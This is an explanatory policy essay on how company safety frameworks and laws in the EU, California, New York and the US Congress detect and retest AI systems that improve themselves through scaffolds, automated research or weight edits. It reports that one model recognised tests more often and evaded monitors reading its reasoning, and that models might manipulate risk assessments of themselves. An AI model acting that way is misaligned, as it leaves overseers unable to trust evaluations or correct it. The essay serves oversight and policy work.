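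Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. A High model requires strong security controls. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

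Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework to version 3.1 in April 2026. Version 3.0, from September 2025, had one level for models that had substantially accelerated AI progress and another for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost. Both levels called for tighter security around the weights. The company also said it would prepare a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable, before using such models internally on a large scale.

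The pace METR estimated at Anthropic, about twice the earlier rate, is close to Anthropic's threshold but well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's framework. The two thresholds also use different baselines, so a company could cross one and not the other.

### A "High" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's decision that Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and Sol does not. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets this threshold, though its staff may already have been using one that did.

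OpenAI responded with closer monitoring, checks of the model's alignment and tighter internal security. Mowshowitz credits the company with admitting that Astra had reached the threshold, but doubts that these measures would be enough when it matters most. OpenAI also reported that Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both behaviours make the next assessment less reliable.

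The rating applies to a model, but OpenAI tested an agent, which is a model running in a scaffold. A better scaffold might raise Sol to High without any training. Scaffolds made a similar difference on the programming contests in the AIDE² experiments, where the cheap Gemini 3 Flash with an improved scaffold beat Claude Fable 5 with the original one. Nobody has shown that this would happen with Sol, but a rating below High depends on the scaffold used in the test.

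### A threshold that Anthropic had plausibly crossed

METR judged that Anthropic's models of 15 July 2026 had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, even though the risk from them was low. Whether they crossed it appears to depend on the factor of two in Anthropic's policy.

In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, but the private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought its private estimate, just under two, was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

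The measurement is much too imprecise for a sharp line. In METR's later assessment, estimates from benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumptions. Cotra, working from that assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. She notes that Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy by 19 November.

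Crossing the threshold triggers one firm procedural requirement: if a risk report covers a model past the threshold, and its redactions would stop an outside safety researcher from judging the conclusions, Anthropic must give at least one external reviewer a nearly complete version. Below the threshold, external review is mostly optional, so a company can avoid the requirement by settling on an estimate of 1.97 when the threshold is 2. It would be safer to apply the requirement as soon as the company cannot rule out a crossing, since a needless review does little harm.

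### Scaffolds rewritten between tests

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that company frameworks leave a gap between tests. Developers already test models with good scaffolds, but they mostly run new tests in response to training events, such as the end of a post-training run or a jump in effective compute. Suppose a company tests a model in January, its agents rewrite their own tools in March, and the next training run ends in June. From March to June, the company would be using agents that nobody has assessed.

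How much this matters depends on how much scaffolds can improve a fixed model's performance. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, better scaffolds mostly made models more reliable at tasks they could already do sometimes. But reliability alone can make a system dangerous, because an agent that usually fails at a long project can start to usually succeed without learning any new step. An agent that succeeds at each step of a ten-step project 90% of the time finishes the project about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 99% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time.

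Some clauses partly close the gap. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", a phrase broad enough to include scaffolds. The current version instead requires a risk report every three to six months, whether or not the company has trained anything. The reports must cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The criticism therefore applies less to Anthropic's current policy than to its earlier one.

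Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a change made just after that date might still not appear in a report for seven months. In that time, AIDE² could try about 2,500 research agents at its usual rate. Anthropic must also publish an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Because this clause compares one model with others, it does not clearly apply when only the scaffold has improved. The 30 days also start when Anthropic makes the determination, not when the agent starts work.

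Version 2 of OpenAI's framework deals with agents more directly. It covers agentic systems, including important ones used only inside the company, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. But OpenAI has to notice the advance before it can apply the clause, and noticing it may require the test that the clause is supposed to trigger.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The operation count includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation before deployment, so it covers some of the computation a model uses to write its own training data.

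Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a person or company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. A scaffold change uses no training compute, and a direct weight edit uses almost none.

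The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models is better suited to scaffolds. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to update their reports when a model's abilities change materially, for example because it gains access to additional tools. However, the Act itself largely doesn't cover research and development before a model reaches the market, when most automated research takes place.

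California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain how they decide what counts as a substantial modification. These larger developers must assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally and send the state summaries of those assessments, normally every three months. The duty to assess internal use is one of the few legal duties that apply to automated research before a release, although the public does not see the summaries.

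New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought the two closer. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A large improvement in an agent's research ability is not in itself an incident, so this deadline would not apply to it.

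Six companies have made voluntary commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor with regular access could monitor self-improvement by all three routes, but only if the standards require companies to keep the relevant records.

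Three bills in Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, too late to affect the company's use of the model in its own research. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, so it best fits automated research. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and if progress continues at twice its old pace, AI would advance in that time as much as it used to in three years.

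### Compute thresholds and the Claude models

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. If his count includes everything that California's does, those models are not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer as long as at least one of its models exceeded that threshold, but some of its best models would be exempt from the reports the law requires for frontier models. Models above 10²⁵ operations would still come under the European presumption.

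Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. A regulator who relied on outside estimates could therefore put a model on the wrong side of a compute threshold, so applying the threshold accurately requires figures from the developer.

The deeper problem is that better algorithms steadily weaken any fixed threshold. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model needs only a tenth as much computing power after

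ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

A developer could then use 10²⁵ operations to match a model that once took 10²⁶. If automated research doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, raising efficiency ninefold a year, this tenfold reduction would take about one year. Automating research therefore makes the rule less effective at detecting the models that this research produces.

Weight self-modification uses very little computation compared with California's threshold. One round of SEAL took about six hours on two H100 chips. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, that is at most 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the threshold is over two million times higher. SEAL used a small model, but even a hundred times as much computation would be far below the threshold.

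Compute thresholds are still useful for deciding which companies deserve attention. They are easy to apply, they spare small developers paperwork, and a company knows before a training run whether it will exceed them. But they work badly as the only reason to retest a system.

### How the triggers compare

The usual list of triggers omits fixed schedules. Anthropic's reports are due every three to six months and California's summaries every quarter, so these rules apply even when nobody has noticed a change.

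| Trigger | Rules that use it | Scaffold improvement | Research automation | Weight self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act, SB 53 | Missed | Covered only if the new model is large enough | Usually missed, because updates need little compute |
| Finished training run | Common in company testing | Missed | Covered, but only once the successor exists | Covered for ordinary training, unclear for direct edits |
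| Release or major update | SB 53, Anthropic, OpenAI, MONITOR bill | Covered only if the developer releases the new agent and counts the change as significant | Covered after internal use has begun | Covered only if the developer releases the changed version |
| Internal use | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SB 53 | Partly covered, inside the company | Covered best | Partly covered, inside the company |
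| Measured acceleration | Anthropic, OpenAI, SAFE AI bill | Covered only if it speeds up AI progress | Covered, but late and with much uncertainty | Covered only if it speeds up AI progress |
| Fixed date | Anthropic, SB 53 | Covered after a delay, if the tests use the current scaffold | Covered after a delay | Covered after a delay, if the tests use the current weights |

### Repeat tests for agents

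Anyone can edit a scaffold in minutes, so requiring a full assessment after every edit would stop ordinary software work. A developer could instead run a short, fixed set of tests every week on the agents it actually uses, and order a full assessment when scores jump, when an agent gains a new kind of tool, or when it gains permission to rewrite its own control code. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues consider the ability to rewrite control code especially important, because an agent that only makes more attempts with the same tools is searching within fixed limits.

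The cost of weekly testing seems manageable for a large company. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper puts the cost of testing one agent on 60 tasks at about $350, so a weekly test would cost about $18,000 a year. A test that small would detect an improvement as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but could easily miss a gain of five points. Full assessments are harder to repeat, since METR's usually take at least one to two weeks.

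Companies that sell access to a model can test the agents they run and the best public ones, but not every customer's private scaffold. They can repeat the tests when customers' results suggest that a much better scaffold exists. A rule based on these tests would cover automated research inside AI companies far better than it would cover independent users.

### Reports on internal research

By the time an acceleration is measurable, automated research has already changed the pace of progress. Earlier warnings would have to come from records of how a company uses its models. Useful figures might include the share of research computing power that agents control, how many experiments they start without human approval, and how long staff used each model before its release. An auditor could compare these figures from quarter to quarter without settling how much of the acceleration AI had caused.

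A count of agents or experiments could mislead, just as a count of lines of code can, because a company might run thousands of worthless experiments. Auditors would also need to examine samples of the underlying work. Anthropic's planned logs of all critical development activity would make this easier, if outsiders could see them.

The strongest objection is that such reports could help competitors. Anthropic redacted parts of the METR assessment for the same reason, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

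Confidential access could reduce the conflict. Under Anthropic's policy, a formal external reviewer sees everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. The reviewer then has 30 days to comment publicly, including on whether the redactions are justified. At least 200 employees also receive the complete report. These arrangements let people who have seen the evidence object to a misleading summary, but Anthropic still chooses the reviewers, with the approval of a trust set up to oversee the company. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full METR assessment. A regulator with a legal right to inspect records would not need a company's goodwill, but it would need staff who could understand the records and security good enough to protect them.

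Audits also need evidence free of distortion by the models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A model's comments may be useful, but it has a conflict of interest when it reviews an assessment of itself. Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, because those systems might manipulate the results.

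### Tests after weight changes

Of the three routes, a weight change gives developers the clearest trigger for a new assessment, because they can detect it in seconds by comparing hashes. But if a model updated its weights every night, it would go through 365 versions a year. At one to two weeks per assessment, a single team would need 7 to 14 years to test them all.

A workable rule would therefore let a model update itself within limits. The developer could run quick tests after each update, including tests of skills the update was not meant to affect, and a full assessment after a set number of updates. It could keep the last fully tested checkpoint and return to it if a quick test failed. The number of changed weights would be a poor limit, since GPT-6 Astra greatly changed a small model's mathematics score by altering 0.016% of its weights.

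Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, a system in a high-risk use such as recruitment may continue to learn after release without a new conformity assessment if the developer described and assessed the changes in advance. This rule suits a system that adjusts to new data in predictable ways, but it would work poorly for direct weight editing, because the edits come from a search and nobody can describe them beforehand.

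### Open-weight models and pauses

Most of these proposals depend on a company controlling the weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, users can change the scaffold, train the model further or edit its values without triggering any requirement on the developer. This takes little equipment. In the Qwen3.5 experiments, each session in which the 27-billion-weight model edited a copy of itself lasted about three hours on a single GPU.

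A developer's main chance to test an open model is before release. The developer could run its own scaffold search, try some inexpensive fine-tuning, and judge the model by the best result instead of the first. This would still underestimate what thousands of users might discover over several years, so the developer would need a margin of safety. Too wide a margin would keep useful models from researchers who need open weights, including those who study how models can modify themselves.

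A pause raises the same question of which route it stops. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has postponed a release to improve its safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and has urged the federal government to adopt pauses in AI training. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

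Holding back a release does not by itself stop a company from using the model for research. A training pause would delay the model's successor and most weight updates, but agents could keep improving their scaffolds. If the pause allowed small experiments, agents could also keep looking for better algorithms, and the company could apply what they had found as soon as the pause ended. To slow all three routes, a pause would have to limit both what the company may train and what agents may do inside it.
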